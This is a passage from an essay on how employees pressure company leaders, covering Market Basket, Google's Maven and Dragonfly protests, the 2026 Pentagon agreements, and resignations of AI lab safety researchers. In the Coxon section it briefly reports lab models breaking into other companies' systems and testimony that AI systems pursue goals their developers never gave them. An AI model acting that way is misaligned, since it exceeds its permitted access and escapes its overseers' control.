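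Shoppers and staff did not rise up over Arthur T. Demoulas's ousting from Market Basket as they had in 2014. Boston 25 News' *Longtime Market Basket CEO Arthur T. Demoulas’ ousting was valid, judge rules* found shoppers who felt sorry for him but kept buying their groceries there. Suspending the organisers first probably helped the board, and so, probably, did choosing an insider as interim chief executive. CBS News' *Market Basket board was justified in firing "imperious" CEO Arthur T. Demoulas* reports that the interim chief executive had been the company's chief financial officer for 26 years. The 2014 board had brought in outsiders.

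Fear may also have played a part. In *What's happening inside Market Basket?* (Chesto, 2025), a head-office worker who supported Demoulas said the workplace had become more hostile than in 2014. But in January, months before the suspensions, a recently retired executive already doubted that staff would walk out if the board removed Demoulas.

A founder who expects his staff to resist could use the board's method just as effectively, by suspending the few people able to organise them.

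### Founders at the AI labs

Elon Musk founded xAI with eleven others in 2023. All eleven had left by the end of March 2026, but Musk remained in control. The departures began in mid-2024. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk face à une fuite de talents* (2026) reports that one co-founder joined OpenAI, another started an investment firm devoted to AI safety, and a third left because of illness. Departures spread over nearly two years put far less pressure on a founder than a joint resignation would.

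Few of the xAI co-founders who left criticised Elon Musk in public. *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Tony Wu, who left in February 2026, thanked Musk for "all those battles we have fought together". The article says his exit was probably unrelated to the recent news that xAI's tools had let users make fake nude images for weeks. Such farewells are weak evidence of loyalty, since people in a small industry have good reasons to be polite to a very rich former boss.

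The co-founders who left xAI may not all have wanted to go. Observer's *Elon Musk Loses Half of xAI's Founding Team* (2026) quoted Musk as writing, when half had left, that the company's growth had "required parting ways with some people". The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk's xAI founding team fully exits* (2026) attributed the last departures mainly to restructuring after xAI merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. In mid-March Musk ordered layoffs and sent in managers from SpaceX and from Tesla, his car company, to audit xAI, so he was relying on people who had already chosen to work for him elsewhere.

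Anthropic's founders have kept joint control, but that reveals little about how the rest of the staff regard them. Some worried employees have left. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit within a week of each other in February 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives. These cases fit the idea that doubters leave first, but confirming it would require evidence that worried employees quit at a higher rate than contented ones, which a handful of public resignations can't provide.

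### Loyalty to the mission

An employee who cares more about a company's mission than about its founder may turn against the founder if he abandons that mission. Someone who took lower pay to make AI safe can judge him by that goal, and may feel betrayed when he falls short of it.

Market Basket offers a rough test of whether this happens. In 2014 employees had reason to back Demoulas whether they were loyal to him or to the company's low prices and profit-sharing, because they expected the new board to abandon the prices and profit-sharing. In 2025 the board promised to keep both and not to sell the company, and few people fought for Demoulas. This fits with many employees having cared more about how the company treated them than about who ran it, although the suspension of his organisers could also explain it.

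A cashier can see when grocery prices go up, but a lab's employees can't check as easily whether it is following its mission. "AI that benefits everyone" can justify either releasing a model or holding it back, and many employees look to the founder to explain which it requires. In November 2023, OpenAI's executives and Toner both appealed to the company's mission and drew opposite conclusions from it. A strong sense of mission also doesn't guarantee good conduct. Bingham, one of the researchers who studied misconduct committed on an employer's behalf, told BYU News that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud, was a "high-mission, strong-values organization".

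Employees who decide that their leaders have betrayed the mission may leave, as Coxon did, and give up the leverage they had as staff.

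## Refusing projects at Google

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract, and more than a thousand objected to a censored search engine for China. Google gave up both projects. Unlike the staff of OpenAI and Market Basket, these employees were opposing their own leaders. Eight years later Google signed a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, and new protests did not stop it.

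### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Software would pick out objects such as vehicles and people so that analysts could concentrate on the useful footage. Google signed on that September as a subcontractor for 18 months. According to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018), the deal was part of a push by Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, to sell to the government.

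Most employees knew nothing about Maven until early 2018, when colleagues began discussing it on internal mailing lists. Gizmodo, a technology news site, broke the story in March, and Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military* traces the public news to a leaked internal email. Global News reported that Google told Gizmodo the technology was for "non-offensive uses only". Objectors answered that better image analysis could also help the military choose targets for drone strikes.

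Employees petitioned Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". The New York Times counted more than 3,100 signatures in April, and the total later passed 4,000, or about one employee in twenty. Dozens of senior engineers signed. Greene defended the contract at a companywide meeting, but by mid-May about a dozen people were resigning over it, according to Fortune (2018).

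Others stayed and refused. Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven* reported that some joined an internal group called the Maven Conscientious Objectors, whose online forum Reuters saw. Nine engineers in the cloud division declined to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates a customer's computers from all other networks and that Google needed to win the most sensitive government work. Bloomberg reported that June that managers had postponed the feature after the nine refused. Their refusal could delay the feature because they would have built it, whereas most of the 4,000 signatories had no work on Maven to refuse.

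On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not renew the contract and that the backlash had been bad for the company, according to Android Authority (2018). Google had not promised to turn down other military AI work, as The Intercept (2018) pointed out at the time, and it kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019.

A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles in which he ruled out weapons, other technology mainly meant to injure people, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. He added that Google would go on working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The petitioners had asked for a broader promise. Google could have argued that Maven itself complied with the principles, since software that labels video for an analyst is not obviously a weapon.

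In October 2018 Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required. Google might well have lost anyway because of the missing certifications, so it is hard to credit the staff with the whole decision.

### Dragonfly

Google closed its censored search engine in mainland China in 2010. In 2017 a small team began building a new one, codenamed Dragonfly, which would have blocked websites and search terms that the Chinese government forbids, including those about human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it until 1 August 2018, when the journalist Ryan Gallagher published leaked documents.

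About 1,400 employees signed an internal letter that month, complaining that they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work. An engineer who had improved a translation or search tool, for example, could have been helping Dragonfly without knowing it. The signers also wanted ethics reviews that included rank-and-file staff. Pichai told staff that the work on Dragonfly was exploratory and that Google was not close to launching anything.

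Jack Poulson, a research scientist, resigned at the end of August and then wrote to US senators about Dragonfly. In September an employee who had looked into the project circulated a memo saying that the app would require users to log in and would link their searches to their phone numbers. Google's managers told recipients to delete it. In November Yonatan Zunger, a former Google privacy engineer who had worked on Dragonfly, said publicly that the head of Google's China operations had kept the privacy and security reviewers out of important meetings. Google disputed that it had bypassed its usual reviews.

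On 27 November a few employees published a second letter under their own names, and more than 700 signed it within days. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, offered to match donations to a fund for colleagues who went on strike or resigned, and pledges soon passed $200,000. In Granovetter's model, the fund would have lowered some people's thresholds for acting by reducing the money they stood to lose. Nobody had to draw on it for a strike over Dragonfly.

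Google's privacy staff seem to have done the most damage to Dragonfly. The project's engineers had been studying searches that people in China made on a web directory Google owned. Gallagher reported in December that the privacy staff had not known about this, objected strongly when they found out, and got the engineers' access to the data cut off. Google then moved engineers to other work. A Google executive told a Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had "terminated" the project.

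Dragonfly also faced obstacles outside Google. Mike Pence, then the US vice-president, had publicly told the company to stop, members of Congress from both parties had criticised the plan, and Beijing had not given Google permission to launch. Any of these could eventually have ended the project. But the politicians learned of it only because insiders leaked it, so the leak probably mattered more than the employees' signatures.

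### The organisers leave

Several of the protest organisers left within two years. Fong-Jones left early in 2019. Meredith Whittaker, who had helped lead the opposition to Maven, organised a walkout with Claire Stapleton in November 2018, in which some 20,000 employees protested against Google's handling of sexual harassment. Both women said that managers had retaliated against them, which Google denied, and both left in mid-2019.

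That November Google dismissed four employees who had been active in protests, including some against its work for the US border agency. Google said they had searched for and shared internal documents outside the scope of their jobs, while the employees said they had been organising. Google had already told staff to avoid disruptive political arguments at work, and it cut its weekly companywide meetings, where employees had questioned Greene and Pichai, to one a month. It later parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its research on AI ethics, in disputes that began over a research paper.

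These changes made it harder for Google's employees to discover what the company was doing and to learn how many colleagues objected.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to Israel's government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads". Employees who objected to the contract doubted this, and the question became urgent for many more employees because of the war in Gaza that began in October 2023.

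On 16 April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of Greene's successor. Police arrested nine people. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day and about 20 more within a week. It said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the organisers said some were only bystanders. Pichai told staff that "this is a business" and not a place to fight over politics.

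Google could fairly say that it was punishing employees for occupying its offices, which nobody had tried over Maven, and not for their opinions. But quieter methods didn't work either. In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Time magazine reported in August that staff said they had received no meaningful response.

### Google withdraws the weapons pledge

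On 4 February 2025 Google rewrote its AI principles and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, another senior executive, explained the change in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that "democracies should lead in AI development", and that companies and governments which shared democratic values should work together to support national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but does not rule out any particular use.

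This was at least the second such promise to lapse. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders obtained a promise that the military would not use their technology. In 2018 Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed a public pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Turner (2026), in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, accuses Hassabis of telling staff that the company's principles had not changed, although Hassabis had co-written the post that removed the weapons ban.

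Hassabis could mean that Google still applies the same test, weighing benefits against harms, and now judges that helping democratic governments passes. Tom Lue, a Google DeepMind vice-president, similarly told a staff meeting in January 2026 that the question was whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks". At the same meeting Hassabis said that he was "very comfortable" with the company's approach and that it was "leaning more" into national security work, according to Claw Times, which repeated a Business Insider report on a leaked recording. Anyone weighing benefits against harms can reach a different answer each year, whereas the 2018 list was valuable to staff because it didn't depend on a fresh judgement.

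### The Pentagon agreement of 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude without limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can cause a company to lose other government business. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to keep Google from accepting the terms Anthropic had rejected.

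Turner wrote a 25-page counter-proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. He says experts on military and surveillance law praised it. He persuaded Dean to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic and asked him to use his position to stop Google's own deal, but Turner doubts that Dean did. Turner finally messaged Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff. They had not acted on the proposal when Google signed the deal. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reported that about 600 employees also petitioned the company to stay out of classified military work.

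In late April, Google signed an agreement that allows the Pentagon to use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement also restricts domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. However, Zvi, in *AI #166*, read the contract as having no functional exceptions, and said that Google had agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto what the Pentagon did with its models and little ability to see it. Google replied that it reviews its public-sector contracts against its policies and principles.

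Turner resigned in June, and by August several employees had said publicly that they had quit over the agreement, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Dean also left, to start a company with three colleagues. Turner welcomed Dean's departure as honouring the 2018 pledge, but acknowledged that no public information connected it with the Pentagon.

Sofia Liguori, a London engineer who used AI to make power grids more efficient, had helped organise a demonstration outside DeepMind's office in February. She stopped working the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October, having decided that petitions were not enough. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said in an interview quoted in HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. No one has tried such a strike at DeepMind, so her view is untested, but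 a petition alone, like the one at Uber in 2017, doesn't interrupt work.

Her resignation did win a concession on a different subject. She revealed that her contract barred her from criticising Google for life, and colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported that on 30 October, nine days after she spoke out, an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. Google also said it had removed the lifetime restriction for new hires, but it did not change existing contracts. That autumn, Wiblin named Google DeepMind among three labs with "serious scandals", and urged staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit.

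### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft's staff won a more specific concession, even as the company dismissed several protesters. The protesters belonged to a group called No Azure for Apartheid, after Microsoft's cloud service, and interrupted company events in 2025, including the fiftieth-anniversary celebration in April. In May Microsoft announced that it had reviewed its work and found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, though it acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

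In August the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of enormous numbers of Palestinian phone calls in Microsoft's cloud. They relied on leaked Microsoft documents and on sources in the company and in Israeli intelligence. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. Later that month employees occupied the office of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the company dismissed some of them. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. He thanked the Guardian for its reporting.

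The protests kept Microsoft's managers aware of the issue for months, but the company acted only when someone produced evidence that a customer was breaking an existing rule. That gave Smith a way to act without conceding that the protesters were right about the rest of Microsoft's Israeli business, most of which continued. Microsoft's action probably had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the data out within days of the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

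### Why Google conceded in 2018 and not in 2026

Google gave up little money by dropping Maven, but Nimbus is small too, so the size of a contract can't by itself account for the change. According to leaked emails, Maven was worth at least $15 million, with hopes that it would grow to $250 million, or about 0.2% of the 2017 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. If Google and Amazon split the Nimbus money evenly over the contract's first seven years, Google would get about $86 million a year.

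Leaving also became harder. Google could let Maven expire without breaking any promise to the Pentagon, but it would apparently breach the Nimbus contract if it stopped serving Israel in response to a protest. And after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, Google's leaders had reason to think that a refusal could lose them far more than one contract. Zvi objects to this excuse because Google signed "under no deadline or pressure". No one had threatened Google in public, but its leaders could see what had happened to Anthropic.

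Even a successful refusal achieves less when other companies can do the work. Maven went on without Google, and Palantir, a defence software company, now sells the military a targeting system under the Maven name. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon listed Google as one of eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). A manager can accurately tell an employee who objects that seven other companies would do the work. These agreements also weaken threats to resign, because an engineer who leaves Google over military AI has fewer places to work that aren't involved in it.

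Most Google staff had less bargaining power than in 2018, but the best AI researchers were still hard to replace. Google was expanding quickly in 2018, but in January 2023 it announced 12,000 job cuts, and ordinary engineers could no longer assume that the company would hate to lose them. Top researchers remained scarce, and several, including a co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for rivals in 2026, while Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, as Axios reported. A joint refusal by the people building Gemini would have alarmed Google's leaders that spring, which is presumably why Turner spent so much effort on Dean. Most of the 600 petitioners had no such leverage. They made up roughly 0.3% of Alphabet's workforce, by then about 190,000 people, compared with 5% for the Maven petition and 97% for OpenAI's letter.

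The concessions also lapsed because Google's leaders could reverse them on their own. The AI principles were company policy, which leaders could change without outside approval or an employee vote. The refusal to build an air gap lasted only until others at Google were willing to build one, and by 2024 the company was selling an air-gapped cloud that the US government had cleared for top-secret work. As far as anyone outside Google knows, Dragonfly has not been revived, but Google's leaders have had little reason to revive it while the Chinese government shows no sign of letting the company back in.

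Google's defenders would say that a company ought to be able to change such a policy, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine and China made rapid progress in AI between 2018 and 2025. They would add that a few thousand engineers have no better claim than an elected government to decide how a democracy arms itself. That is a serious argument against giving staff a veto over military work, but a weaker defence of how Google made the change, since people who had joined or stayed because of the pledge learned from a blog post that it was gone.

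The Maven protest did have some effect. The weapons pledge stood for more than six and a half years, during which Google stayed out of the kind of work that the petitioners feared most, or at least had to explain why a given contract did not count. A protest can delay such work in this way, but for a longer-lasting promise, staff would need one that someone other than the company's leaders can enforce, such as a clause in their own contracts. DeepMind's British employees asked for a promise of this kind in the dispute over the lifetime gag, but Google had not agreed to it by early November 2026.

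## Resigning in public or staying and refusing

In 2018, nine Google engineers delayed the air gap by refusing to build it. Eight years later, Turner and Liguori resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who think their companies are taking reckless risks can also refuse or resign. Nearly all of those the public has heard of resigned, partly because a refusal inside a company seldom becomes news.

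### Departures before September 2026

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people. It pledged the team 20% of its computing resources. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike had been disagreeing with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had been "struggling for compute".

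OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately, and Lawfare concluded that the company was no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Altman publicly agreed with Leike and said the company had "a lot more to do". Eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board announced a safety committee that included Altman. On the same day, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue similar work.

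More of OpenAI's safety researchers left that summer. Fortune (2024) listed eight, including John Schulman, a co-founder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been ready to forfeit his shares rather than promise not to criticise OpenAI, estimated that nearly half of the staff working on long-term risks had left. Not all of the researchers left in protest. Schulman, who also went to Anthropic, said he was not leaving because of a lack of support for safety research at OpenAI.

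In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for much more capable AI, left and said that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready. OpenAI disbanded his team too. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced in January 2025 that he had left and was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development.

The two resignations of February 2026 were largely unrelated. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and the company went ahead with the plan. Later that month Anthropic dropped a commitment in its safety policy that had applied regardless of what its rivals did. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics work, quit because the company had announced an agreement with the Pentagon before defining the safeguards.

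None of these people is known to have reversed the decision they objected to. Leike and Brundage may even have left their remaining colleagues worse off, because each led a team whose job was to raise such concerns, and OpenAI broke up both teams when their leaders left. But OpenAI might have broken up the teams anyway, and Leike used his posts to tell outsiders about a shortage of computing power that they could not have seen.

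### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.

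Coxon argued that both companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not accuse either company of faking its safety work. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. He had worked there for four months and left before any of his Anthropic shares vested.

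Axios called him a whistleblower, but he had disclosed no particular act of wrongdoing. He described what his colleagues believed and predicted where competition would lead them. Outsiders can't check such a prediction against documents, so it matters a good deal whether current employees agree with it.

Two senior colleagues did so publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

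Hubinger's percentage is a personal judgement about an event with no precedent, and The Next Web pointed out that many serious researchers give far lower figures. The worry was not new. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. Hubinger himself had argued in 2025, in an essay mainly for other researchers, that alignment was still a hard, unsolved problem, but in September the worry reached a larger audience.

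*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Axios reported more than 115 million views soon afterwards. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, so far fewer people must have read the argument. The Wall Street Journal also ran an article, and one participant in the later debate argued that Coxon must have arranged it with a journalist beforehand. If so, an employee who resigns on impulse should not expect the same attention.

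### What followed and what he caused

Several things that people might credit to Coxon happened before he resigned.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July | More than 1,300 employees of the labs sign a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development | Nolan |
| Before 8 September | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training after their models break into other companies' systems | Nolan |
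| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a model significantly more powerful than any it has released | Nolan |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, favours voluntary slowing and binding rules | Nolan |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns | Huamani |
| By 9 September | Hubinger and Marks agree with him in public | The Next Web, Nolan |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for the industry to slow down | Amodei's essay |

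The statements by Hubinger and Marks are the clearest effect of the resignation, because both were replying to the man who resigned. The resignation can't have caused the pauses or Pachocki's post, which came before it.

It is harder to tell whether Coxon influenced Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that companies coordinate on pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. The essay appeared four days after Coxon's posts, and outside evaluators would partly address Coxon's complaint that companies were deciding alone. But Amodei already had the break-ins, the July letter and Pachocki's post to respond to, and a company usually needs more than four days to agree internally on such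 a commitment. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published or how strongly he argued, but the dates alone aren't enough to tell.

Coxon had urged other researchers to consider whether to "put your head down" or call for different conditions. Two DeepMind employees, Kirsch and Liguori, resigned the following month, but they did so over military work. Despite Coxon's warning, investors valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion when it listed in November.

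On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council. He said that the leading companies don't know how to stop AI systems from pursuing goals their developers never gave them, and called the companies "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to an AFP report in the Jamaica Observer, *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026). The council has little power over how companies in San Francisco train their models, but it would probably not have invited him if he had objected only at an internal meeting.

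### The argument for being dismissed

Around the time of Coxon's resignation, people who follow AI safety argued on online forums about whether quitting was the right method. One proposed that employees instead refuse harmful work until the company dismisses them. If the company's whole direction is harmful, this person argued, employees should do no work until it changes course, for example by stopping its training runs.

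His argument rested on the harm a dismissal would do to the company. Leaders of AI labs present themselves as thoughtful and sincere, and many of their best people joined for that reason. If they fire a respected colleague for saying a project is wrong, the rest of the team will trust them less, and investors may too. They foresee this, so they would rather negotiate. A refuser also keeps a job that might otherwise go to someone with fewer scruples, and takes a visible risk every day, which makes the objection harder to write off as a career move.

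Several replies disputed the first step, arguing that a rich company doesn't have to dismiss anyone for refusing. It can move the refuser to a pleasant job with no influence, wait for an unrelated mistake, and dismiss them for that. By then the refuser no longer controls when they leave or how their departure is explained, as they would have if they had resigned.

Others objected that outsiders can't easily verify a refusal. When someone resigns, everybody knows, and knows that everybody else knows. Someone who stays, declines some tasks, argues with colleagues and gives away part of the salary may be doing what they claim, or may have found a comfortable reason to keep the job. One critic added that respectable people who stay lend their reputation to whatever the rest of the company does. Another thought that years inside a lab distort a person's judgement, so leaving is partly a way to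 think clearly again.

It is also hard to say which tasks to refuse. Safety researchers in particular seldom receive an order that the public would see as clearly wrong. Their employer asks them to make the next model behave better, but they object that it should not exist yet. If they refuse all work for that reason, the company can fairly tell the press that it dismissed them because they had stopped doing their job.

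Former staff also have influence that a sidelined employee lacks. They can speak freely unless a contract forbids it, and several have used their experience to found research organisations. In favour of staying, a former OpenAI researcher recalled deciding on his first day not to work on anything harmful, including making models more capable, and keeping to that decision. But he had an easy-going manager and an established reputation, and he said the company was different then.

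The participants had almost no cases to support their arguments. One sceptic asked for comparisons between people who refused and people who resigned publicly in industries such as tobacco and leaded petrol. Google's air-gap engineers are the best example of refusal at a large technology company, but nine of them refused together. A lone researcher who declines one experiment among hundreds withholds much less work.

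An employee can use both methods if she refuses first. If she is sidelined after refusing, she can still resign and describe how the company treated her refusal. The case for quitting straight away is therefore strongest when she has nothing specific to refuse, or when she expects the public to listen now but not in six months. Coxon could plausibly have given both reasons, since his complaint was about the race itself and the break-ins were in the news.

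### Breaking and binding

People who study how democracies decay ask a similar question about officials and other insiders. Adam Fefer, a researcher at the Horizons Project, a US pro-democracy organisation, distinguishes "breaking" with an institution from "binding" within it. *When Loyalties Shift*, which he co-wrote for Just Security, gives an example of each. Staff at the US Social Security Administration broke with it by resigning rather than handing over sensitive records. The example of binding is a group of Ohio National Guard members who used encrypted chats to discuss whether to take part in deployments they thought political.

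Breaking and binding roughly match Hirschman's exit and voice, but binding also includes quietly influencing colleagues, which a manager may never hear about, and staying in a post to keep a more obedient person from taking it. Waging Nonviolence's *Why loyalty shifts are key to defeating autocrats* (2026) gives the risk of a more obedient successor as a reason to be careful about resigning. It also describes resignations that led to others, as among federal prosecutors in Minneapolis.

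Fefer and his co-author think the two approaches help each other, because insiders can organise and gather information while outsiders draw attention. Coxon and Hubinger fit this description quite well, although nobody has suggested that they planned it. Hubinger's agreement would have drawn far less notice if Coxon had not resigned, and Coxon's account would have been easier to dismiss if every colleague had stayed silent.

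### Pinckney and Trilling's study

The most relevant data come from *Breaking Down Pillars of Support for Democratic Backsliding* (Pinckney and Trilling, 2025). Backsliding, which other scholars call erosion, is the gradual weakening of democracy, usually by elected leaders. Pillars of support are the groups a government can't do without, such as security forces, civil servants and businesses. Pinckney and Trilling drew a random sample of backsliding periods and recorded the actions of protest campaigns and of members of four pillars. They found that campaigners shifted a pillar's loyalty most effectively through quiet diplomacy and relationship-building, and that insiders were particularly effective when they stopped cooperating.

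A political organiser who summarised the paper for one of the forums gave the figures behind these findings:

- When a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach to a pillar, the pillar moved towards democracy about 39% of the time.
- When insiders refused to cooperate, they succeeded in 67% of cases.
- When insiders protested in words, they succeeded in 33% of cases.

The paper's abstract supports the direction of these results but gives no percentages. The organiser concluded that lab employees would do better to refuse specific work and stay than to resign with a statement.

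The 39% is how often outsiders won a group over, and the 67% is how often members of such a group got results by withholding their work. Comparing them doesn't show whether quiet persuasion is a worse choice for an employee than refusal. Someone may need to persuade others before enough people will refuse.

The comparison between 67% and 33% is more relevant to an employee, but it doesn't show that refusing caused the better result. Almost anyone can make a speech, but officials can refuse only what their jobs involve, such as signing a court order. Refusers may therefore have succeeded partly because they held important posts. The sample is also small. Verbal or physical protest made up 57% of the 293 tactics in the data, or about 167, leaving only about 126 for all other methods, including non-cooperation. The organiser acknowledged that loyalty shifts are rare, that the sample is small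 and that the results are correlations.

Just Security's *Big Tents and Collective Action Can Defeat Authoritarianism* reports a more striking result from the same researchers. People who relied only on elections, lawsuits and legislation stopped backsliding in about 7.5% of cases, compared with 51.7% where there was also a campaign of protests, boycotts or strikes. The same caution applies here, because large campaigns presumably form more easily where the government is already unpopular.

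### How a lab differs from a state

One forum reader objected that people who resist authoritarian governments face violence and blacklisting, which AI companies can't impose, so speaking out should work better at a lab. The organiser replied that the study covers elected governments, whose defectors mostly risked their careers and friendships. An engineer who speaks out at a lab risks much the same, plus her shares, so the two groups are fairly comparable in what they stand to lose.

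Police officers who refuse to make a political arrest can argue that the order is illegal, and a court may agree. Courts are much less likely to protect an engineer who refuses to train a more powerful AI model, because the training is generally legal and she is setting her own judgement against her employer's.

Campaigns against democratic erosion can also turn their support into votes. Cebul (2025), in *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion*, argues that such movements must eventually work through political parties and elections, and that they struggle when the leader they oppose is popular. Employees who oppose a popular founder face the same difficulty, but they have no election to turn to, even if they win over most of their colleagues.

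The largest difference is that labs have competitors, as Google's staff found with Maven. When a tax office refuses an unlawful order, no rival office can carry it out instead. Coxon says competition keeps many of his former colleagues in their jobs. It makes refusal less effective as a way of slowing the whole industry, but it matters much less when employees object to what their own leaders are doing with the company's power, because a rival's progress doesn't help those leaders finish the project.

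## Open letters from AI staff

Employees of rival labs can't easily coordinate to refuse work, but they can sign the same letter, and did so three times between 2024 and 2026. In June 2024 a small group asked the labs for freedom to warn the public about the risks of AI. In February 2026 staff at Google and OpenAI backed Anthropic against the Pentagon. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees asked the US government to help make it possible to slow AI development.

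### A right to warn

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the other six, all from OpenAI, stayed anonymous. Five still worked at a lab, and only one of those, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

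The signatories argued that labs know far more than outsiders about the dangers of their systems and have only weak duties to tell governments. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements prevent them. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much either, because they concentrate on illegal conduct, and no law yet covers many of the risks. The signatories asked the labs for four commitments:

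1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish critics through pay they have already earned, such as vested shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, and let current and former staff take concerns to the public or to any of those bodies as long as they protect trade secrets.
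4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

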